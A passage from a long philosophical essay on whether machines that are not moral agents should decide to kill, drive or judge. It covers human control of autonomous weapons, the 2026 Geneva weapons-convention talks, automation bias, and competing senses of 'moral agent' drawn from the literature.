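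Criminal courts already let defendants give up their right to a trial by pleading guilty, often for a shorter sentence. A court might one day offer the man with the spare key a similar choice between waiting eight months for a human judge and seeing an AI judge within a week. He could waive his own claim to be recognised, or to hear a person's reasons. But his neighbour, who lost the £900 and perhaps his trust in the people next door, may also want a person to decide how serious the crime was, and he has not agreed to give that up.

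## Human control and the rules for autonomous weapons

People have to exercise control over a weapon before it strikes, because they can't reverse a strike the way an appeal court can reverse a machine's wrongful prison sentence. Governments have been arguing in Geneva for more than a decade about what that control should consist of, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

### A ban, a limit or a person who decides

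The argument from moral agency concludes that people should not deploy AI systems to decide whom to kill. A state that accepted this conclusion could give up autonomous weapons. It could also keep them for jobs that the role premise doesn't cover, such as shooting down missiles over an empty sea. Or it could use the technology against people but have a person make every decision to kill, which would make the delegation premise false.

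A complete ban on autonomous weapons goes further than the argument supports, because it would cover even the Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. Someone who thinks the objection can be outweighed might not want to ban weapons that attack people either.

Human control also appeals to people who have no opinion about moral agency, because a person may catch a weapon's mistakes. But the two reasons lead to different rules. If the person is there to catch mistakes, a second machine could do her job, and the army should remove her once tests show that she causes more mistakes than she prevents. If only a moral agent may decide to kill, she has to stay even if she makes the results slightly worse. Governments that all call for human control today could therefore disagree sharply once the machines improve.

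### What a person has to know and be able to stop

Human control means that a person understands, directs and can stop what a system does. Before the drone that killed the farmer took off, its commander needed to know what would make it attack, how often it confused one vehicle with another, who else used the valley, and how quickly that could change. She could then limit where the drone flew, for how long, and what it attacked. During the flight, someone had to see what it was about to attack, with enough time to think and a way to stop it. That person also had to be free to stop it without expecting a reprimand for every strike she delayed.

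A group of government experts has been working on rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Their draft of summer 2026 divided control into similar parts. Bonnie Docherty listed them in a Human Rights Watch statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The draft required a responsible chain of command to be able to assess whether an attack met legal obligations and ethical considerations. It also required limits on factors such as the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Only a human could change the targets or the mission, and people had to be able to deactivate the weapon.

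Most of that list concerns the power to direct and stop the weapon. The commander's knowledge of the weapon depended more on a separate clause, which required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Without that requirement, she could set limits for a drone and still have little idea what she had allowed it to do within them.

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, described stricter conditions in a paper for the November conference, which RIIAL's *Santa Sede* summarises. People must still be able to control the weapon when communications are poor, and must have a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse to use force. If operations move too fast for that, the Holy See does not count nominal supervision as control. The condition about communications is hard to meet when the enemy is jamming the radio. An army could program its drones to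 fly home when they lose contact, but then the enemy could defeat them with a jammer. Resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous drones.

### The farmer's lorry under three arrangements

Suppose the army requires an officer to approve each strike. A drone finds a farmer's lorry under a tarpaulin and sends her a picture labelled "rocket launcher". She will probably approve the strike if the picture and label are all she has, since a covered lorry looks much like a covered launcher. But she may save the farmer's life if she can order another pass or ask a patrol whether farmers use that track. Approval helps when she has evidence besides the machine's conclusion and time to examine it. The requirement also fails safely, because the drone won't strike without her approval.

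If the officer has only a veto, the drone displays its target and attacks 30 seconds later unless she stops it, so the farmer dies if she falls asleep. An officer who studies the picture and lets the countdown run has made a decision, just as if she had pressed a button to attack. But an officer supervising twenty drones may never have looked at the lorry. If she hasn't, a moral agent could have decided whether to kill the farmer, but none did, and the role premise seems to require more than the opportunity to decide.

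The army could also set limits before launch and not intervene after that. The commander might confine the drone to one stretch of the valley for one hour and allow it two attacks. The operator of such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains. The chair of the expert group asked states whether people could exercise control in this indirect way, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

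Whether they can depends on how much remains to be decided after launch. For a Harpy searching for active hostile radars, little does. In a farming valley, the commander has left the crucial question, whether a covered lorry is a launcher, to the drone. Targets can also change after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A commander who listed the bus as a target in the morning might kill its civilian passengers in the afternoon. The committee therefore wants states to use autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. That rule would protect the bus but would not have protected the farmer, because a rocket launcher is military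 by nature and the drone had classified the lorry as one.

Having an officer approve each strike is the best of these arrangements for the farmer, if the officer has time and evidence. But an officer who has neither has less control than a commander who spent a day choosing the limits. So an army can't show that people are in control just by showing that someone approved each strike.

### When approval is a formality

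During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and its crew had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited. The crew decided to fire, but they had little information beyond what the system displayed.

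More time does not always solve the problem. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers perform a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that it failed to report, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. The experiment shows that a person supervising a machine won't necessarily make an independent judgment. It can't show how often an officer would make the same mistake, because the volunteers were not soldiers and nobody's life was at risk.

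The speed of recent targeting suggests that human approval may be a formality, but this is hard to judge without knowing how many people checked the targets and what they could see. An officer using the systems that Schwarz and Renic describe may have only 45 seconds for each target. The Washington Post reported that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Working around the clock, one officer checking all of them would have had less than a minute and a half for each, while twenty officers sharing the work would have had almost half an hour.

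Even half an hour to review a target may not be enough if a machine has chosen the evidence. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) is concerned about AI agents that combine reports from drones, satellites and intercepted messages into one picture of the battlefield. Such an agent can choose which sensors to consult, how to interpret conflicting reports, how to break a commander's goal into smaller ones, and what information to keep from earlier cases. By the time an officer sees a recommended target, the agent has made most of the choices that led to the recommendation. Davidovic compares it to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaves out the video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings the charge in good faith, but the police officer has determined the outcome.

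But commanders have always relied on other people to select evidence for them. A general in 1944 saw a few pages that his staff had distilled from thousands of reports, and nobody concluded that he wasn't in command. Losing sight of the raw evidence is therefore an old problem. The argument from moral agency can explain what is new when an AI agent selects the evidence. A staff officer who leaves out a report is a moral agent who has judged that it doesn't matter, and the general can ask her why, but nobody may have made that judgment when an AI agent leaves it out. Davidovic's example doesn't show this difference, because the prosecutor in it was misled by a person.

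Davidovic also considers the reply that people exercise judgment when they design and test the system. She answers that the system's reasoning on the battlefield depends too much on circumstances for their intentions to explain a particular result. A second machine could monitor the first, but this raises the question of who monitors the second. She thinks her argument leads logically to a ban on using such agents for this work, but she considers a ban unrealistic. Instead, she recommends better testing and technical safeguards, and wants armies to stop treating a person's nominal involvement as a safety measure.

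If an officer approves every target for a month, she may be inattentive, or the system may have been right each time, so it is easy to misjudge whether her approval is nominal. An army could find out by mixing false targets with the real ones and blocking any attacks on them, much as airports add images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures their screeners examine. If she approved the false targets, she would not be in control of the real attacks either.

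### Who objects, and on what ground

The Holy See comes closest to the argument from moral agency. Its 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova* holds that only the human being, not the machine, is truly a moral agent, who acts freely and accepts the consequences. In August 2024, its envoy in Geneva told the expert group that autonomous weapons "cannot be considered as morally responsible entities". He added that no set of algorithms, however complex, could replicate human moral judgment, as reported in the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024). On this view, no advance in technology could make a machine a moral agent.

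In a November 2026 paper, the Holy See also argues that machines "can make only calculations", while moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as people, as quoted by Payne in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*. According to RIIAL, it also says in the paper that obeying the laws of war is necessary but not sufficient, because it leaves open whether delegating lethal force is legitimate in the first place. On this view, even a weapon that never broke the law would be unacceptable. The Holy See raises hacking, biased data and programming errors as additional objections.

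Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026 says that people cannot delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). In October he said that decisions affecting life, liberty and the use of force must always be subject to effective human supervision, which would cover courts as well as armies. Supervising a decision is less than making it, so he might accept a system that gives an officer a veto and enough time to use it. In the same speech, reported in Infobae's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026), he opposed giving AI systems legal personality because it could hide human responsibility. That objection doesn't depend on the premise that AI is not a moral agent, because a company could use a legally responsible machine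 to avoid blame even if the machine were a moral agent.

The Red Cross and the Holy See both want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross also wants to ban those whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon that targets people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would use such weapons and that criminals and armed groups would get hold of them. The Red Cross ends its paper by saying that humans, not machines, should govern warfare, but its reasons are mostly about law and prediction. It would have less reason to forbid a weapon that could reliably recognise wounded soldiers, while the Holy See's reasons would be unaffected.

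Campaigners mix these grounds. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots warned of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability, and the coalition's director added a threat to human dignity. The coalition's *Box V* (2026) welcomed a sentence in the then-current draft stating that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. That sentence resembles the status premise but need not rest on it, since a colonel can't pass his responsibility to a captain, who is a moral agent.

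Russia accepts human control but rejects new rules about it. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that states should choose their own "forms and methods" of control, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, which leaves a great deal to the commander. Neither government claims that machines are moral agents. ThePrint reported that the chair of the expert group pointed out in March that the laws of war bind states and individuals, not machines. Someone who thinks existing law is enough can accept that completely, because they think the commander has the same duties whatever the weapon is.

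AI companies with a stated policy have also relied on other grounds. Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, but dropped the promise in 2025. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons because the models were not yet reliable enough, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. According to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026), companies that hesitated to help the Pentagon build autonomous weapons faced threats of a backlash, so they may find such a policy difficult to keep.

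### The experts' text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting. The report sets out elements for "an instrument", which could be a treaty or a non-binding document. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, restrict systems that cannot comply with the laws of war, and require control and human judgment to ensure compliance.

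The description depends on what a weapon can do, not on why somebody built it. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that officers select a target when they pick out a particular formation, but not when they name only a class of targets. The distinction in the Pentagon's directive is nearly the same.

The chair's account of the agreed elements does not include moral agency. The closest the draft came was a reference to ethical considerations, which the delegates cut. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text. The delegates also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and limited the text to humanitarian law, leaving out human rights law. According to the Washington Post's account, relayed by IANS,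 American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on revisions on the last day and removed a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack.

The text requires human judgment, but only to ensure that attacks are lawful. If a machine could ensure that just as well, the stated purpose would give no reason to keep a person involved. The wording is also looser than campaigners wanted. Docherty had urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". On the final day, Türkiye's delegate quoted the phrase as "control and human judgment", which does not specify who or what has control. The delegation said for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. An army could probably comply by setting limits before launch, as it does with the Harpy.

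Davidovic notes that another set of international talks, on responsible military AI, does use the term, listing the "erosion of human moral agency" among its central concerns. The worry is that people will stop exercising moral judgment, and that could happen whether or not the machine has any.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Human Rights Watch and its partners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol to the treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also wanted a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays the Guardian's reporting. In October, 163 states at the UN General Assembly had voted for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted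 against, and nine states, including China, abstained.

The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that all the others support. Russia objected on the first day to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups take part, and the conference could not adopt an agenda, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation was deliberately dragging out the talks. They thought the United States wanted a statement everyone could accept, though it also opposed a binding commitment and had suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also preferred a non-binding agreement. China, which had abstained in October, was among the states that said they supported or were open to a new protocol.

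The delegates finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). They gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity.

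A binding protocol might still change little. Türkiye's delegate said that the word "must" in the experts' text only reflects obligations that states already have. The Red Cross had asked for the ban on targeting people so that the text would add to existing law. The mandate's focus on humanitarian law also leaves little room for the Holy See's question of whether armies may delegate killing even when the law permits the attack.

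States that want a stricter treaty could negotiate one through the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Governments avoided the consensus rule in a similar way in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. The United States and Russia never joined it, and several European members have since left because they fear a Russian attack.

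## Whether the premise is clear enough to carry the argument

Most rules about machine judges and autonomous weapons call for a human being or for human judgment, so lawyers can apply them without knowing what a moral agent is. But anyone who argues that machines should not kill, drive or judge because they are not moral agents needs to know what the term means. It appears in both the role premise and the status premise, and the argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning.

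Suppose a shop assistant reasons that only adults may buy whisky, and that Tom, who is 34 but throws tantrums, isn't really an adult. Both claims are true only if "adult" means someone over a certain age in the first and someone who behaves maturely in the second, so nothing follows about whether Tom may buy whisky.

### One sense at a time

People mostly use "moral agent" in four senses. A *conscious* being has experiences, such as pain. A being that is *responsive to moral reasons* can see that an act would hurt someone and hold back because of it. An *answerable* being can explain and justify its actions when others demand it. A *functionally autonomous* thing acts without outside control and can change the rules it acts on, which is roughly what Floridi and Sanders require.

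For each sense, the table shows whether a reasonable person could accept both premises in that sense. The status premise is read here as a claim about today's systems.

| Sense of "moral agent" | Killing | Driving | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious | Yes | No, the role premise fails | Only for sentencing |
| Responsive to moral reasons | Yes | No, the role premise fails | Only for sentencing |
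| Answerable | Doubtful, because of the role premise | No, the role premise fails | Only for sentencing |
| Functionally autonomous | No, both fail | No, both fail | No, both fail |

The bottom row fails for all three kinds of decision. The status premise is false of any weapon, car or sentencing program that works alone and keeps learning. It is still true of the Harpy, whose rules are fixed, but the role premise would then forbid the Harpy to choose a radar to attack and allow a drone that rewrote its own targeting rules in flight, although people who worry about autonomous weapons worry more about the drone. A sentencing program would likewise count as fit to judge once it could revise its own scale of punishments.

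In the driving column, the status premise is plausible in the other three senses, but the role premise isn't. If a car that feels nothing hits fewer cyclists, the cyclists have lost nothing that a human driver's feelings gave them. Responsiveness to moral reasons matters when someone decides how much room to leave a cyclist, but legislators and engineers can decide that beforehand, because the same few choices come up millions of times. And after a crash, the company that holds the car's records can explain what happened, perhaps better than a driver who was looking at his phone. (Someone who agrees with the German ethics commission about true dilemmas could still accept both premises for those rare cases.)

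The argument against AI judges fails for the parts of a court's work where people mainly want accuracy, such as finding out whether a neighbour took £900. Requiring whoever decides such questions to answer for the decision would also rule out juries, which give no reasons. Sentencing is different because the court is deciding how severely to condemn someone who is present and can ask why.

Answerability is doubtful as a requirement for deciding to kill, because someone other than the decision-maker can answer for the decision. The farmer's family can demand an explanation from the army, whether or not the drone can give one. This supports a rule that a named officer must answer for each weapon, but it doesn't show that only an answerable being may pick the target.

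### Where the meaning shifts

People who make the argument seldom keep to one meaning of "moral agent". The sociopathic soldier makes the role premise attractive, but he is conscious, so he is disqualified by his failure to respond to moral reasons. The quickest defence of the status premise is that a drone feels nothing. An objector who uses the soldier to support one premise and the drone's lack of feeling to support the other has changed the meaning of "moral agent" between them.

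The objector can repair this in two ways. One is to add that only things that can feel respond to moral reasons, as Véliz argues and Semler denies. The argument would then hold however well machines come to reason, but it would depend on one of the most disputed claims in the debate. The other is to leave feeling out and argue that the machine doesn't respond to moral reasons. That is easy to show for the Harpy but harder for a language model, and it may stop being true as machines improve.

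Sellers can exploit the shift as well. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) quotes Noel Sharkey's warning that applying the word "moral" to a machine is a "linguistic 'trojan horse'" that brings in human concepts the machine lacks. An army that bought drones with "ethical" software might claim that moral agents were choosing its targets.

The word "decide" can also shift in meaning. Dai separates two ideas of agency. A *mechanistic* agent takes in information and acts on it. A *volitional* agent actively makes decisions in line with its own desires. In the mechanistic sense, the drone decided to bomb the farmer's lorry. But the role premise seems to be about decisions in the volitional sense, and in that sense the drone may not have decided anything.

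### If the machine decides nothing

This puts the status premise in conflict with the delegation premise. Johnson argues that computers are not moral agents because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If she is right, the status premise holds. But something without beliefs or intentions seems to make no decisions, just as a stray shell makes none, so the people who built and launched the drone made any decisions there were. Those people are moral agents, so the role premise does not forbid anything they did. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) comes close to this view when it treats such weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers made.

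Robillard, who denies that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility, had already made a general argument from this conflict. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he objects that both Sparrow and Purves et al. imagine a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them, which he considers incoherent. He states the argument more fully in a blog post from the same year, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*.

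1. An autonomous weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or it isn't.
2. If it isn't, people are responsible for any harm that they should have foreseen and could have prevented, and other harms are accidents.
3. If it is, the weapon is responsible in proportion to its autonomy. It may also have rights or interests, so switching it off might be a serious wrong.
4. So no weapon makes a genuine decision for which it bears no responsibility.

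Robillard himself concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". He thinks autonomous weapons are social institutions in physical form, and argues that it makes no moral difference whether software or an office building full of workers carries out a set of procedures. He grants that a weapon might do something none of its makers intended, but says the same can happen in any collective enterprise. He also thinks that talk of a responsibility gap is dangerous, because it gives designers and commanders an excuse not to examine what they did.

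In step 1, the word "agent" covers several abilities that don't always occur together. Robillard counts something as an agent in the morally relevant sense if it can guide itself by moral and other reasons, can bear responsibility, and can have rights or interests. A guard dog, for example, has interests but bears no responsibility. Dai reports that List and Pettit define an agent much more simply, as something that represents how things are, has states that specify how they should be, and acts when the two don't match. A simple robot qualifies, but only some agents meet the further conditions for responsibility. On that definition, a weapon could make decisions without being responsible for any of them. Robillard could reply that such decisions aren't "genuine". But if "genuine" just means that the decision-maker is responsible, step 4 is true by definition and critics of autonomous weapons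 needn't deny it.

A case can also be settled without any person or other agent deciding it. The judge who tossed a coin to set a prison term is one example, and Robillard's office building is another. Suppose one clerk in a pensions office ranks the files by how complete they are, a second sets the number of claims the office can pay that month, and a third stamps "refused" on everything below the line. A widow loses her pension because a form was missing. Neither the clerks nor the building considered whether she should lose it.

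Robillard can say that the clerks are to blame for running the office this way, and he may be right. But even if the widow knew whom to blame, she could complain that nobody made the decision she was entitled to. His argument is a good reply to someone who thinks nobody can be responsible for what a weapon does, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a person ought to have decided.

That complaint depends on reading the role premise as a requirement, "A moral agent must decide whom to kill", rather than as a prohibition, "Only moral agents may decide whom to kill". The judge with the coin obeys the prohibition, since the coin decides nothing, but he breaks the requirement because no one decides. An objector who relies on the requirement can agree that a drone is not an agent at all. The delegation premise then needs only its second claim, that no person decides, and it no longer conflicts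 with the status premise.

The requirement has to specify how much the person must decide. It rules out most artillery if someone must consider each victim, but the Harpy satisfies it if choosing a kind of target is enough. It would be more useful to require that people settle every *moral* question on which the killing depends, and to let machines settle questions of fact. In the valley, the commander had decided that the drone could destroy rocket launchers, and the drone made a factual mistake when it took the lorry for one. But suppose a real launcher had stood beside a family's house. Unless a person had already settled how to weigh destroying the launcher against the family's lives, the drone would have attacked or held back without any moral agent having answered that question.

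This version fits the reasons for the role premise better than a rule about who pulls the trigger does. But it gives objectors less than many of them want, because it wouldn't protect the farmer. His death is a reason to demand a more accurate drone or an officer with time to check.

### Whether vagueness is fatal

A word can be ambiguous, with more than one meaning, or vague, with one meaning that has borderline cases. "Adult" in the whisky example is ambiguous, and an argument that switches between its two meanings is invalid. "Tall" is vague, because nobody can say exactly how many centimetres tall someone must be to count. Much of the trouble with "moral agent" is ambiguity, which choosing one sense removes. Each of the four senses would still be vague, but people often make workable rules with vague words.

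Competence to stand trial is one such term. Courts won't try a defendant whose mental illness stops him from following what is happening. In Dusky v. United States (1960), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant must be able to consult his lawyer "with a reasonable degree of rational understanding" and must understand the proceedings. "Reasonable" and "rational" are both vague, and psychiatrists can disagree about the same defendant. Yet the test works tolerably well, because most defendants are clearly competent, a judge has the authority to rule on the rest, and everybody knows what the ruling is for.

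"Moral agent" lacks some of these advantages. No court has the authority to decide which machines qualify, and people want the decision for different purposes, such as knowing whom to blame or whom to trust with a weapon. But a rule about weapons would still have clear cases. An adult soldier is a moral agent in any sense that matters here, while the Harpy can't feel, answer for what it does or respond to moral reasons. Countries could therefore agree on a treaty on weapons like the Harpy before philosophers agree on whether language models are moral agents.

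Legislators can also replace a vague condition with a precise one that roughly matches it. Many countries let people vote at 18, although some 17-year-olds have better judgment than some 40-year-olds. A rule that requires a human being is also easy to apply but inexact. It lets in sociopaths and would exclude a machine that met every condition for moral agency. These errors matter little as long as no such machine exists, but they would matter more if one did.

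### Moral agency as a matter of degree

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, consider a machine's capacity for moral agency more of a sliding scale than a yes-or-no matter. They ask philosophers to define the scale and to work out what happens to moral theories when a lesser agent replaces a full one. They add that the concept of moral agency may be altogether inadequate for machines, and that people may need a new one.

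If moral agency comes in degrees, the role premise has to specify how much of it a decision requires, and the amount could vary from one decision to another. Most American states let sixteen-year-olds drive alone, but none lets them serve on a jury. The Supreme Court treated competence similarly in 2008, when it ruled that a defendant who is fit to stand trial with a lawyer may still be unfit to conduct his own defence. Someone who accepts driverless cars but rejects machine judges may likewise think that judging requires more moral agency than driving.

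Robillard's argument has trouble with degrees of responsibility. He says that a weapon with some real autonomy would be responsible in proportion to it, so he already allows that a weapon could be partly responsible. He can't simply answer that people are responsible for the rest, because shares of responsibility needn't add up to a whole. The two boys who killed James Bulger were less responsible than adults would have been, and it doesn't follow that their parents were responsible for the remainder.

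Madock also relies on a sharp threshold. He describes a paradox in which a weapon could be held responsible only if it had human-level moral reasoning, but anything with that ability would deserve full moral consideration. Much of the point of these weapons, he argues, is that they don't deserve it, so a weapon would become useless the moment it became permissible to use. If moral agency comes in degrees, there may be no such moment. "Useless" also seems too strong, since armies use human soldiers, who deserve full moral consideration, and a robot that deserved the same might still have practical advantages, such as better night vision.

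### Deciding when it is unclear what qualifies

People may have to decide what to do with a machine before anyone knows whether it is a moral agent. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) think it is better to risk counting some things as moral agents when they aren't than to risk excluding some that are. They also discuss Johansson's proposal to treat anything that shows the usual outward signs of a moral agent as if it had the underlying abilities.

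Whether it is cautious to call a machine a moral agent when we are unsure depends on what follows from the label. If the label only entitled the machine to a hearing when people criticised it, a mistake would do little harm. But under the role premise, the label also removes an objection to letting the machine choose whom to kill. A hospital that isn't sure whether a man is a surgeon does not let him operate. Caution about excluding machines makes most sense if they might suffer, but then the question is whether they are moral patients.

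Someone with a pro tanto objection can take the doubt into account directly. Suppose he thinks a death is twice as bad if something that isn't a moral agent decided on it. The commander described earlier must choose between forty civilian deaths with soldiers and twenty-five with autonomous weapons. Let *p* be the chance that the weapons are moral agents, and suppose the extra badness disappears if they are. Each of the twenty-five deaths then counts, on average, as 2 − *p* ordinary deaths. His objection rules out the weapons if 25 × (2 − *p*) is more than 40, that is, if *p* is below 0.4. He can therefore be quite unsure whether the weapons are moral agents and still know what to do. An absolute objector has a harder problem, because he must say whether a 1 per cent chance that the machine is *not* a moral agent is enough to forbid it.

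### Three proposals to change the question

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate over which conditions a machine must meet to be a moral agent is so confused about its main concepts that it is often unclear whether opponents are addressing the same question. They also think its main disagreement has little practical importance. Johnson, for example, disagrees with Floridi and Sanders about whether a computer can be a moral agent, but none of them would put one in prison. Behdadi and Munthe would ask instead how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible.

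This lets people decide separately for each practice whether a machine may take part. An inquiry into a mistaken air strike might accept a drone's account of what it detected as evidence, while a rule kept the drone from choosing targets near houses. But people will want to know why a machine may take part in one practice and not another. If the answer is that it can't take a defendant seriously as an equal, the argument depends once again on the machine's abilities. If the answer is that only results matter, it dismisses, without a reply, the objection some people have even to machines that get good results.

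Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would avoid the question by not building machines that reason morally. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a home for elderly people can do a lot of good or harm, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Trainers just make sure it is safe. Their other example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator still decides. They recommend building safe machines, limiting where people use unpredictable ones, and placing a moratorium on selling robots that can supposedly reason about ethics.

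The distinction between a situation and a role usefully explains why a machine can work in a hospital or a court without taking over anyone's moral decisions. The moratorium fits the argument from moral agency less well. It would allow the sale of a drone with no ethical software that bombs whatever looks like a launcher, but might block the sale of one that could refuse to fire on a hospital. It would also give up whatever good such refusals would do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it is often unclear what a machine should refuse. They imagine a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start. The example also counts against simple safety devices, because the lock that traps her can't take her reasons into account.

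Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, use that example to argue against a general refusal to build machines that reason morally. They would decide case by case, depending on the kind of system, its setting and its purpose. A toaster only has to be safe, but safety doesn't settle what a machine should do when it could rescue someone, when protecting one person endangers another, or when safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her medicine. They think a machine may need to make moral judgments in those cases if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

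Formosa and Ryan consider an emergency on the road a clear case, because a car has no time to consult anybody. Robbins suggests keeping self-driving cars in zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, much as a dishwasher does its work inside a box. Formosa and Ryan answer that this would leave people everywhere else exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous. They are much warier of weapons, and say that the concerns about them are reasons either to ban robots designed to kill people or to think very carefully before using them.

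This approach gives up a firm rule. Formosa and Ryan admit that nobody has yet given a systematic account of when a person must stay involved, and an army could use their conditions to get rid of the officer who approves each strike. It would argue that she is slower than the enemy's drones, just as a passenger is too slow to take over a car before a crash. To resist this, Formosa and Ryan would need to explain why human slowness justifies leaving the decision to the car but not to the weapon, perhaps by pointing out that an army can often choose not to launch the weapon.

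They also use "moral agent" in a thin sense. They call a car a simple artificial moral agent if it is programmed with the rule that maximising happiness is right, and therefore counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. The car need not understand what a pedestrian is or why a pedestrian's death matters. Engineers can reasonably use the label this way, but if a treaty that let only moral agents choose targets did the same, a general could comply by adding a few lines of code that count civilians.
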